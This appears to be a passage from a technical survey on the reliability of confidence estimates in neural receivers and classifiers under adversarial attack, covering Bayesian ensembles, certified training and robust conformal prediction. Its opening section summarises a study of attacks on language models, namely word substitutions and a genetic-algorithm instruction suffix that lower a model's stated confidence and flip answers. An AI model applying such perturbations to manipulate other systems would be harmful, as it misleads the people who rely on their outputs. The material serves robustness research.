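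### Confidence that language models state

A language model can state its confidence as part of its answer, for example "B, 80%". The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the probabilities the network computes internally. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether small changes to a question could lower the stated confidence. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical questions, common misconceptions and yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

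One attack repeatedly replaces words with synonyms, swaps neighbouring words or deletes words to find a version of the question that lowers the model's stated confidence. It succeeded on 42.5% of questions, and the average confidence over all questions fell by 7.6 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the prompt. On the reasoning questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell from 96.1% to 95.1% when it gave only an answer and an overall confidence, but from 85.5% to 66.9% when it also stated a confidence for each step.

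The attack also changed many answers, although its objective depends only on confidence. On average, it changed 42% of originally correct answers and 74% of originally wrong ones. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because deleting or swapping words can change a question's meaning.

These attacks aim to lower confidence, so they don't measure how easily an attacker could make a model confident in a false answer. But they show that an answer can change without the stated confidence falling. When GPT-3.5 answered the questions about misconceptions directly, more than a fifth of its answers changed, while its confidence fell on only 9% of questions, so at least half of the changed answers came with no loss of confidence.

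Obadinma and Zhu also used a genetic algorithm to find a string of words that lowers the model's confidence on many questions when added to its general instructions. Across their attacks, average confidence fell by up to 30%, and common defences were mostly ineffective or made matters worse. They repeated some tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, but all four models are now several generations old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

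## Averaging over many networks with Bayesian methods and ensembles

Recalibration treats all LLRs of the same size alike, so it can't single out the wrong ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks can single them out if the networks disagree about the corresponding bits.

Several methods can produce the networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws sets of weights from the posterior over weights, almost exactly if it runs long enough. Variational inference draws them from a simpler approximation to that posterior. Dropout, a form of variational inference that needs little computation, switches off randomly chosen neurons both during and after training, so every run uses a slightly different network. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Its members aren't samples from a posterior, but their outputs are averaged in the same way.

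### Agreement and disagreement

Suppose the true value of a bit is 1 and an attacker has disturbed the signal. Five networks each return an LLR. The receiver converts the LLRs to probabilities, averages the probabilities and converts the average back to an LLR.

| | LLRs of the five networks | LLR of the average | Probability of the wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks disagree | −10, −8, −1, +3, +5 | −0.2 | 56% |
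| All five fooled | −10, −9, −8, −7, −6 | −7.2 | 99.9% |

Because the networks disagree in this example, the decoder receives something close to an erasure, although the decision is still wrong. Averaging the LLRs would give −2.2, or 90% confidence in the wrong value, because extreme LLRs dominate that average. Averaging probabilities limits their influence. If a fifth of the networks assign probability 1 to the true value, the average can't assign the wrong value a probability above 80%. If the input fools all the networks, averaging hardly helps.

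Whether one perturbation can fool every network depends on how much their weak spots have in common. Suppose the gradient of each network's LLR has a part of length $c$ that all the networks share and a part of length $u$ of its own, at right angles to everything else. To first order, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the average LLR of $K$ networks by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{c^2+u^2/K}.$$

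With $c=0$ and $u=1$, averaging ten networks reduces the largest change per unit of perturbation from 1 to 0.32. With $c=u=1$, it falls only from 1.41 to 1.05, and adding more networks cannot bring it below 1. Even without a shared part, ten networks reduce the change only moderately, which may help explain why Gloeckler and colleagues gained so little by averaging ten NPE networks.

Some of the shared sensitivity is correct for the training data. In the earlier example of a transmitted $+1$ shifted to −0.5, every well-trained network returns an LLR near −10, so averaging them doesn't help.

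### Bayesian modules in a receiver

Raviv and colleagues tested Bayesian averaging in a receiver for four phones that transmit at the same time to four antennas. For each phone, a small network estimates the probability of each possible symbol from the received signal and the current estimates for the other three phones. The receiver does this in three rounds, with separate networks for each round, so it has twelve networks in total. An overconfident network can cause errors in the networks that use its output.

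Their method uses dropout to make each module Bayesian. It trains the modules round by round, so later modules learn from the averaged outputs of earlier ones. In operation, each module averages the outputs of five random versions of itself. For comparison, they also applied dropout to the whole receiver and averaged only its final outputs.

On a simulated linear channel, the modular method matched the symbol error rate of ordinary training with up to 0.2 dB less signal power for QPSK and up to 1 dB less for 8-PSK, which sends three bits per symbol. Bayesian training of the whole receiver did worse than ordinary training on this channel. Raviv and colleagues explain that it calibrates the final output but leaves the modules inside overconfident. On a non-linear channel, whole-receiver Bayesian training beat ordinary training, but the modular method was still best at most signal strengths.

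In one of their experiments, ordinary and Bayesian training gave similar symbol error rates with a single round of modules, but the Bayesian receiver had a lower ECE and left fewer bit errors after decoding. Both receivers used an ordinarily trained decoder, so the decoder seems to have benefited from better probabilities rather than more accurate symbol decisions. With two or three rounds at 15 dB, the modular method had the lowest symbol error rate and the lowest ECE.

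Raviv and colleagues then made the decoder Bayesian too, treating each of its five iterations as a module. In a simulation of phones moving around indoors, the Bayesian detector and decoder each contributed gains of up to 0.8 dB. The main drawback is the extra computation, since every module runs several times, although parallel hardware can avoid much of the delay.

These tests used little pilot data and included no attacker. With 8-PSK, the receiver learned each channel from only 384 pilot symbols before it detected 14,976 data symbols. So few examples leave many sets of weights plausible, and averaging over them corrects for overfitting. The gain grew with signal strength, which fits this explanation because the shortage of pilots matters more when there is less noise. Raviv and colleagues caution that Bayesian learning may not improve reliability if the assumed prior or likelihood is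 wrong, and an attacker makes the likelihood wrong.

### Do input gradients cancel?

Some researchers have argued that Bayesian networks resist attacks even without special training. *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods* (Vadera, Shukla and colleagues, 2020) reported "excellent robustness" for ensembles sampled from the weight posterior, and found that robustness increased with the number of networks.

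Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, offer a theoretical reason. Suppose a network has two inputs, which are equal in every training example, and the correct output is their sum. Linear networks with weights $(4,-2)$ and $(-2,4)$ both fit these data perfectly. An attacker who changes the input from $(1,1)$ to $(0.5,1.5)$ lowers the first network's output from 2 to −1 and raises the second's from 2 to 5, but their average remains 2. A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives the two sets of weights equal probability, so their sensitivities to this attack cancel.

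The general argument assumes the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. If a network fits perfectly everywhere on the surface, its loss has no gradient along the surface, so any gradient it has points away from the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues show that for every such network that is infinitely wide, there is another with the same outputs on the surface and the opposite gradient away from it. If the posterior weights these networks equally, the gradients cancel in the average.

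They prove that it does under four conditions: the network is infinitely wide, the weights have independent Gaussian priors, the average uses the exact posterior, and the surface is flat. Under the first two conditions, the network becomes a Gaussian process, whose average output after training is a weighted sum over the training inputs $x_i$:

$$\bar f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

The function $K$ depends on $x$ only through the length of $x$ and its inner products with the training inputs. A tiny step at right angles to the surface doesn't change either of these to first order, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved surfaces too, because for many choices of $K$ only nearby training points have much effect.

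The theorem concerns only the gradient at points on the surface, so a larger step can still change the output. Individual networks also remain sensitive. The premise about the data fails for a neural receiver, because Gaussian noise pushes received signals in every direction. At best, the argument could hold approximately for strong signals.

Bortolussi and colleagues attacked networks with 512 hidden neurons on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. The table shows accuracy on clean images and the share of images on which projected gradient descent (PGD) failed.

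| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attack failed | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| Variational | 97.4% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gave the most robust networks, though they were somewhat less accurate on clean images. Across more than 1,000 networks, accuracy and robustness rose together under HMC, whereas the most accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust.

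### Errors in the attacks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, accept the theory for infinitely wide networks but reject the experimental evidence. They examined the published code behind several robustness claims and found errors that had weakened the attacks.

One problem is the choice of gradient. A Bayesian classifier uses the average of its networks' probabilities, so an attacker should raise the loss of that average. If $p_k$ is the probability that network $k$ gives the true class, the correct gradient is

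$$\nabla\Big(-\log\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)=\sum_k\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla(-\log p_k).$$

The earlier attacks gave every network the same weight. Suppose one network gives the true value of a bit a probability of 0.01% and another gives it 90%, and both LLRs are equally sensitive to the input. With equal weights, the network that is already wrong contributes ten times as much to the gradient as the other, whereas in the correct gradient the network that is still right contributes about 900 times as much. Vadera and colleagues also used equal weights and present the result as the exact gradient of the ensemble's loss. Their findings are therefore open to the same objection, although Feng and colleagues don't discuss them.

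Another error is to apply the softmax function twice. Standard attack software is written for raw scores, which it converts to probabilities with softmax, but Bayesian networks usually output probabilities already. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a prediction of 100% into one of 23%, which distorts the gradient. Very large scores also caused numerical overflow in the code, so many gradients came out as zero, which is another form of gradient masking.

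With these errors corrected, accuracy under PGD on MNIST fell from a published 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.1% for variational inference. The corrected attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, three times the limit in the table above, so these results don't directly replace the table's. But Bortolussi and colleagues also averaged gradients with equal weights for that table.

The closest their paper comes to an answer is a test with ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by querying the network. ZOO was also less effective against Bayesian networks. They chose it because it had worked on networks with masked gradients, so the result is some evidence that the robustness wasn't purely a coding error, though weaker evidence than a failed attack with the correct gradient would be.

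Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks with HMC, dropout and two kinds of variational inference, which fit a distribution over either the network's weights or the functions it computes. They tested whether the networks could classify attacked images and detect both attacks and unfamiliar kinds of images.

For both detection tasks, the classifier rejects its most uncertain predictions first. The score is its average accuracy on the remaining images as the rejection rate rises from 0 to 99%. In an even mix of clean and attacked images, a perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. To fool the detector, the attacker takes 40 steps to cause a wrong prediction and then 40 more to lower the network's uncertainty. In the test with unfamiliar images, the attacker lowers the uncertainty on pictures of clothing shown to a digit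 classifier.

| MNIST network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Attack detection score | Unfamiliar image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Variational, weights | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Variational, functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% | | |

Most of the detectors did much worse than random rejection because they rated the attacked images as more certain than the clean ones. Without an attack, the networks scored about 84% on unfamiliar images. Averaging was also no more accurate than the ordinary network under attack, and Feng and colleagues found no significant difference at smaller perturbations either.

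They say all the methods fail at attack detection, which is slightly too strong for HMC. HMC scored 60.2% on MNIST, which is better than random, but only 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST. More accurate inference therefore seems to protect the uncertainty estimates somewhat, even though the predictions themselves collapse.

Some earlier evidence for attack detection also came from errors in the code. Feng and colleagues re-examined a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, which used dropout to separate attacked photographs of cats and dogs from clean and noisy ones. The code clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1 although they ran up to 255, so the noisy images lost most of their content and looked nearly identical. After Feng and colleagues fixed this and other errors, detection was no better than random.

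The HMC experiments don't settle how an exact posterior would behave under attack. The network had only 100,000 parameters, and the attacks targeted 100 samples from a short run, which may have explored only a small part of the posterior. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit for HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters. The receivers that Saini and colleagues attacked are larger, so engineers would have to use an approximation that needs less computation.

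### Steering the whole predictive distribution

An attacker can also choose what the averaged prediction should look like. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker specify a target distribution $\pi_A$ over outputs and search for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid x',D)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon .$$

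The attacker needs only samples from the weight posterior and gradients of the likelihood. The gradient of this objective contains a ratio of two averages over the weights, so estimating both from a small sample would bias the result. The algorithm removes the bias by combining estimates from samples of different, randomly chosen sizes.

In one example, a Bayesian network predicts a wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements, and the attacker aims for a prediction with twice the original mean and four times the variance. A perturbation of length 0.7 raised the predicted probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 90%. That perturbation is large, since the vector of scaled measurements that Arce and colleagues list for their example wine has a length of about 0.75.

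Smaller changes misled a digit classifier with two hidden layers of ten neurons. On clean data, its predictions were much more uncertain for pictures of letters than for digits. A perturbation of length 0.5, or about 0.02 per pixel if spread evenly, nearly removed this difference. It was easier to make the classifier uncertain about digits than certain about letters. This fits with averaging, because an averaged prediction is certain only if nearly all the networks confidently agree.

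Uncertainty was harder to manipulate in a simple regression with 1,000 data points and two unrelated inputs. Most of the uncertainty came from noise of constant size, which the attacker can't change by altering the input. When the two inputs were strongly correlated, the attack worked despite the large dataset, because the data contained little information about what happens when the inputs differ.

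Keeping the network secret gave only limited protection. In the wine example, an attacker who had the training data but didn't know the network's architecture shifted the average prediction almost as well as one with full knowledge. Arce and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty of a deep ensemble by treating its members as posterior samples. This required very little change to the algorithm, so lacking a formal posterior doesn't protect a deep ensemble from the attack.

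### Bayesian training with a guarantee

Defences can also build robustness into the training of a Bayesian network. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, replace the usual likelihood of each training label $y$ with

$$\lambda\,p(y\mid x,w)+(1-\lambda)\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}p(y\mid x',w).$$

Weights that fit the clean data but fail under a small perturbation therefore receive less posterior probability. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 0.25, so the worst case counts three times as much as the clean input.

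Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation, so Wicker and colleagues use a lower bound from interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each neuron can take. If a layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, and its inputs lie within $r$ of $\mu$, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $W\mu+b$. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1, zero bias, and inputs $1\pm0.1$ and $0.5\pm0.1$ has an output of $1.5\pm0.3$. The bound can be loose because it ignores dependencies between the neurons' values. If two neurons both equal the same input, their difference is always zero, but the method gives a range of $\pm0.2$ when the input can vary by $\pm0.1$.

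After training, the same calculation can certify an averaged prediction. It finds the lowest probability that each sampled network could give the true class and the highest it could give every other class, then averages these bounds over the networks. If the true class's average lower bound is above every other class's average upper bound, no perturbation of the allowed size can change the decision. This test is conservative because it in effect allows a different perturbation for each network, while a real attacker has to use the same one for all of them.

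Wicker and colleagues certified up to 75% of MNIST test images and 73% of Fashion-MNIST images against changes of 0.1 per pixel. On MNIST, no images could be certified for networks trained in the usual Bayesian way or for networks trained on PGD attacks, although about 80% of the PGD-trained networks' predictions withstood PGD. Training with the guarantee also made the networks more uncertain about unfamiliar images.

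Feng and colleagues object that inference with the changed likelihood is no longer Bayesian inference for the original model. The minimum depends on the label, so the new likelihood's values needn't add up to 1, although Wicker and colleagues call it a well-defined probability. If perturbations could move the probability that a bit is 1 anywhere between 30% and 70%, the worst case would be 30% for each value, a total of 60%. In practice, the method penalises weights that make the network sensitive to its input, and the resulting distribution isn't an ordinary posterior.

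Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the equal-weight gradients in this paper's attack code. Because of these errors, an HMC network scored 40% accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST, where Feng and colleagues would expect about 6%. The certified results don't depend on that code, because they come from bounds instead of attacks.

The certificates hold for a fixed set of sampled networks. If the receiver or classifier draws new weights for every prediction, the guarantee becomes statistical. The drawbacks are clearest on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the best network had about 50% of its predictions certified, for changes of only 1 step out of 255 per colour value. Feng and colleagues attacked the same dataset with changes of 8 steps. Accuracy on clean photographs was around 60%, compared with 93 to 95% for the Bayesian networks Feng and colleagues tested, which were much larger.

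## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Recalibration and averaging return a probability for each hypothesis. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of hypotheses and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It works with any trained network, however badly calibrated, and doesn't need a model of the noise. But it requires new signals to come from the same source as the examples used to set its threshold, and an attacker can violate that condition.

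### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network $q$ and $N$ labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. Each example gets a score that is high if the network gave the true hypothesis a low probability, such as

$$s_i=-\log q(\theta_i\mid y_i).$$

For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $t$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$ rounded up. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 90. For a new observation $y$, the method returns every hypothesis whose score is at most $t$. If the 90th smallest score is 2.3, the set contains every hypothesis that the network gives a probability of at least 10%.

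The theorem states that

$$P\big(\theta\in\Gamma(y)\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\Gamma(y)$ is the returned set and $\theta$ the true hypothesis. Its premise is that the held-out examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The true hypothesis of the new example also has a score, and by exchangeability that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the scores. It is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, and in that case the set contains the true hypothesis. A poor network doesn't break the guarantee but produces larger sets. With fewer than nine held-out examples, $k$ exceeds $N$ and the set has to contain every hypothesis.

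The 90% is an average over both the new example and the choice of held-out examples. For one fixed set of 99 held-out examples, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Because the guarantee averages over inputs, coverage can also be well below 90% for some groups of signals. The theorem doesn't cover inputs an attacker has chosen, because they are not exchangeable with the held-out examples.

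### Sets of symbols in a demodulator

Cohen and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a small network that learns from a few pilots to recognise eight possible symbols. Imperfect transmitter hardware distorts the symbols, and the channel rotates them by a random angle. The naive method adds symbols to the set, most likely first, until the network's probabilities for them total at least 90%. With few pilots, these sets contained the transmitted symbol less than 90% of the time because the network was overconfident. The sets from all the conformal versions contained it at least 90% of the time, but they were larger.

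Split conformal prediction trains the network on half of the pilots and sets the threshold with the other half, which is wasteful when pilots are scarce. Cross-validation trains several networks, each without some of the pilots, and scores every pilot with a network that wasn't trained on it. This takes more computation than splitting but gave smaller sets. For a 90% target, its theorem guarantees only about 80% coverage, but coverage stayed above 90% in the experiments. Averaging over a Bayesian network's weights also generally made the sets smaller.

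The results were similar when Cohen and colleagues classified signals into 24 modulation types, and the average coverage of the naive sets was again below 90%.

A set with more than one symbol can still be informative. Neighbouring 16-QAM symbols usually differ in only one of their four bits, so a set of two neighbours determines three bits and leaves one open. For very short messages, a receiver can build a set of whole messages, as a list decoder does, and use a checksum to choose among them.

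### When the size of the set is fixed

Sometimes the receiver can act on only a few hypotheses. If interference affects one of several subcarriers (narrow frequency bands within the channel), a receiver may be able to block only one or two of them. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Narrowband Interference Detection via Backward Conformal Prediction*, therefore fix the size of the set and estimate how likely it is to miss the affected subcarrier. If $q$ is now the score of the most likely subcarrier left out, and $s_i$ are the scores of $N$ held-out examples, their estimate is

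$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_i s_i+q}{(N+1)\,q}.$$

For example, a network gives four subcarriers probabilities of 97%, 2%, 0.5% and 0.5%, and the receiver blocks only the first. If these probabilities are correct, the chance of a miss is 3%. If the average score $-\log q$ over 1,000 held-out examples is 0.3, the estimated chance of a miss is 7.8%.

Score each input $1/\hat\alpha$ if the prediction set misses and 0 otherwise. The guarantee is that the average score over all inputs is at most 1. A miss after an estimate of 1% therefore counts ten times as much as one after an estimate of 10%. If the estimate were always 3% but the true miss rate were 6%, the average would be 2, which violates the guarantee.

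On simulated Wi-Fi signals, the conformal estimates met this condition in every setting. The network's own probabilities often understated the risk, and temperature scaling didn't reliably correct this. With 16 subcarriers, where blocking some carried a larger penalty than blocking others, temperature scaling violated the condition by more than the uncorrected probabilities did. The conformal estimates were about as accurate for individual inputs as the other two if the score was well chosen.

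A follow-up, *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to locating a phone and choosing a radio beam. It notes that a useful bound on the miss rate for each individual input is generally impossible without further assumptions, so the guarantee has to be an average. In both papers, the simulated interference was random, not optimised against the detector, and the held-out and test examples came from the same simulation. The results therefore don't show how reliable the estimates would be against a jammer that adapts to the network.

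### How a change in the signals breaks coverage

Random interference is enough to break the guarantee if the held-out examples don't include it. In *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2025) simulated 8-bit messages under bursts of noise. When the threshold came from other interference conditions, ordinary conformal prediction produced lists of candidate messages that left out the transmitted one 15.1% of the time, against a target of 10%.

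Their remedy gives more weight to held-out signals that resemble those expected under the current conditions. A second network estimates the weights from information such as when a burst starts and how long it lasts. Weighting with these estimates brought the error rate to the target while keeping the lists short. At a 15% target, the average list had 1.19 messages, compared with 1.15 with the exact weights.

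Weighting is much less promising against an attacker. The receiver would need to know how the attack changes the distribution of signals, and the theory assumes that the probability of each message given the received signal stays the same. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that bursts violate this assumption, though their method still worked. An attacker who shifts a transmitted $+1$ to where a $-1$ normally arrives violates it deliberately. Yoo and colleagues leave guarantees under adversarial conditions to future work.

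For a single bit sent as $+1$ or $-1$ with a noise variance of 0.5, the LLR is $4y$, where $y$ is the received value. If the permitted error rate is 1% and there are plenty of held-out examples, the threshold excludes a bit value only when the LLR against it exceeds 2.58. The set then contains both values when $y$ lies between $-0.645$ and $0.645$, and one value otherwise. If an attacker shifts every symbol by 0.5 toward the opposite one, a perturbation with a quarter of the signal's power, the sets miss the true value 5.3% of the time instead of 1%.

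### Raising the threshold

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) restores the guarantee for perturbations up to a given length $\delta$. If no such perturbation can raise the score of any hypothesis by more than $M$, the method replaces the threshold $t$ with $t+M$. Whenever the ordinary set for the clean input contains the true hypothesis, the enlarged set for the attacked input also contains it, so coverage stays at or above $1-\alpha$ for every attack within the limit. Only the clean input has to be exchangeable with the held-out examples.

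In the one-bit example, a shift of 0.5 can change the LLR by at most 2, so the threshold rises from 2.58 to 4.58. The table compares the prediction sets with ordinary decisions, which always pick the more likely value.

| Method | Attack | Only the right value | Both values | Only the wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | None | 92% | – | 8% |
| Ordinary decision | Shift of 0.5 | 76% | – | 24% |
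| Conformal set | None | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Conformal set | Shift of 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| Robust conformal set | None | 42% | 58% | 0.1% |
| Robust conformal set | Shift of 0.5 | 18% | 81% | 1% |

The robust set meets its coverage target under attack, but it contains both values for most bits even without an attack. The 1% error rate is measured over all bits, including those for which the set contains both values and so cannot be wrong. Among the attacked bits for which the set contains a single value, about one in twenty is wrong.

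For a deep network, nobody has a simple formula for $M$. Gendler and colleagues obtain one by randomised smoothing, the method behind the certified calibration bounds described earlier. They take a score $S$ between 0 and 1, average it over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise $v$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, and transform the average:

$$\tilde S(y,\theta)=\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{v}\,[S(y+v,\theta)]\big),$$

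where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This smoothed score changes by at most $\delta/\sigma$ under a perturbation of length $\delta$, whatever the network. Suppose the score is 1 minus the network's probability, and the ordinary threshold admits classes with an average probability of at least 10%. If the perturbation is half as long as $\sigma$, the raised threshold admits every class above 3.7%. If it is as long as $\sigma$, the limit falls to 1.1%.

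More smoothing noise means the threshold rises less, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues found that networks not trained to handle the noise often gave large, uninformative sets.

### Coverage and set size on images

On CIFAR-10 photographs with a 90% target, an attack reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal sets to about 30%. The robust sets of Gendler and colleagues kept the target coverage and were only slightly larger on average.

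Their theorem assumes the exact average over the noise, but a computer can only estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) restores the guarantee by allowing for the estimation error. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), however, this correction often makes the sets trivial, meaning that they contain every class.

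Later methods try to make the sets smaller. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* replaces smoothing with bounds on the network's output over all permitted perturbations, similar to the interval bounds in Wicker and colleagues' Bayesian training. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) keeps smoothing but derives tighter limits on how much a score can change. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) covers most, but not all, perturbations drawn from an assumed distribution, so it suits random disturbances better than an attacker who looks for the worst one.

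The other difficulty is computation, since smoothing can take thousands of network runs per image. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each image, but its guarantee holds on average over the noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can break coverage, so the receiver has to draw new noise after the attacker has committed to a perturbation.

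Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, make a similar trade for certificates, which show whether a perturbation could have changed a prediction. On ImageNet photographs, standard smoothing certified 70% of predictions using 2,000 network runs per image. Their replacement certified 56% using 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the class. It limits wrongly certified predictions to an average of 5% of inputs, and the rate in their test was 2.3%. The standard certificate's guarantee applies to each image separately.

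Robust coverage is possible without larger thresholds if the attacker controls only part of the input. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) studies detectors of malicious network traffic and computes the score only from quantities that the attack leaves unchanged. A neural receiver usually has no such quantities, because a jammer close to the base station can alter every received value unless it is confined to a few frequencies.

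An attacker can also enlarge the sets without reducing coverage. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that searches for the perturbation that produces the largest set. Robust thresholds don't prevent this, and they make the sets larger even without an attack.

### Adjusting the threshold as errors occur

Another group of methods gives up the assumption of exchangeability altogether. They raise the threshold after every miss and lower it after every success. In the version that Cohen and colleagues use to predict signal strength, a parameter $\lambda$ that widens the interval changes by

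$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\gamma\,(\text{miss}-\alpha),$$

where "miss" is 1 or 0 and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$, one miss raises $\lambda$ as much as nine successes lower it, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% for any sequence of data. On two sets of recorded measurements, this reached the target with intervals about 8% wider than the naive ones, which fell short of it. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, prove coverage guarantees of this kind on adversarial data, with stronger forms of coverage than a simple average.

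The guarantee limits only the long-run fraction of misses, so an attacker who strikes rarely can cause a miss each time without violating it. The method also needs the true answer after every prediction. A predictor of signal strength gets it from the next measurement, but a receiver can confirm the transmitted bits only for blocks that pass their checksum. If an attack makes a block fail, the receiver cannot determine which of that block's prediction sets missed the true bits.

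### When a decoder can use erasures

For a single bit, a set with both values is an erasure, which the receiver passes to the decoder as an LLR of zero. It is an honest output when the receiver can't rule out either value. If any two codewords differ in at least $d$ positions, an ideal decoder can correct $e$ errors and $f$ erasures whenever

$$2e+f<d,$$

so an error costs as much as two erasures.

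An LDPC decoder fills in erased bits using parity checks. If a check contains a 1, a 0 and an erased bit, the erased bit must be a 1. The decoder can then use this bit in other checks, and it continues until no check has exactly one erased bit. For a long code with three checks per bit and six bits per check, this works when up to about 43% of the bits are erased at random. The remaining bits have to be right, because the decoder would use a wrong bit to fill in others incorrectly. The erasures should also be scattered, but corrupted pilots can spoil many neighbouring symbols at once, and an attacker who knows the code could target bits that share checks.

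The robust sets in the table fail this test because they erase 58% of the bits even without an attack, which is above the limit of half for a code with two coded bits per information bit. With a stronger signal, where the noise variance is 0.1 instead of 0.5, robust sets for the same shift erase under 1% of the bits when there is no attack. Under the attack, they erase 19% and get 1% wrong, while ordinary decisions get 5.7% wrong. The decoder can correct that mix of erasures and errors more easily than the errors from ordinary decisions.

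Even prediction sets that work well discard information on clean signals. At a noise variance of 0.5, exact LLRs allow a code to carry up to 0.72 information bits per coded bit. Ordinary conformal sets reduce that to 0.63, only slightly more than the 0.60 for hard decisions without confidence values. Where few attacks are expected, a receiver would therefore do better to keep its LLRs and erase only the bits that there is a specific reason to doubt.

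The perturbation limit also has to apply to each symbol. If it covers only the whole grid, the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on one symbol, and a robust set that allows for this contains both values for practically every bit. If the attacker can exceed any realistic limit per symbol, or cause more erasures than the code can fill, the base station has to request the block again or fall back on another receiver.

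## Inference that allows for corrupted observations

Erasing a bit discards everything the receiver knew about it. A less drastic option is to change the rule that turns data into a posterior, so that suspicious observations still count, but for less. Generalised Bayesian inference does this by replacing the negative log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss $\ell(\theta;x_i)$, which can be any measure of how badly the parameter $\theta$ fits observation $x_i$:

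$$\pi(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;x_i)\Big).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. Setting $\beta=1$ and $\ell=-\log p(x_i\mid\theta)$ gives back Bayes' rule.

### One exponent for all the data

Keeping the log-likelihood and changing only $\beta$ gives a power posterior, proportional to $\pi(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)^{\beta}$. For a single bit, the exponent multiplies the LLR. If the two bit values have equal prior probabilities, an exponent of one half has the same effect as a temperature of 2 and leaves the decision unchanged. With unequal priors, the decision can change. For example, if the prior log odds are +3 and the LLR is −4, the posterior log odds are −1 under Bayes' rule and +1 with an exponent of one half.

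A power posterior is exactly right if the model overstates the information in all the data by the same factor. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, where the true variance is 4 and the model assumes 1, an exponent of 1/4 restores 95% coverage. For the 100 copies of a symbol that share half their noise variance, an exponent of 2/101 gives the correct LLR.

Corrupted observations are a different problem because, as *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* points out, the exponent reduces the weight of clean and corrupted data equally. Suppose nine sensors report a value of 1 and a faulty tenth reports −49. With Gaussian noise and a flat prior, the exponent changes only the posterior's width, and the mean stays at −4.

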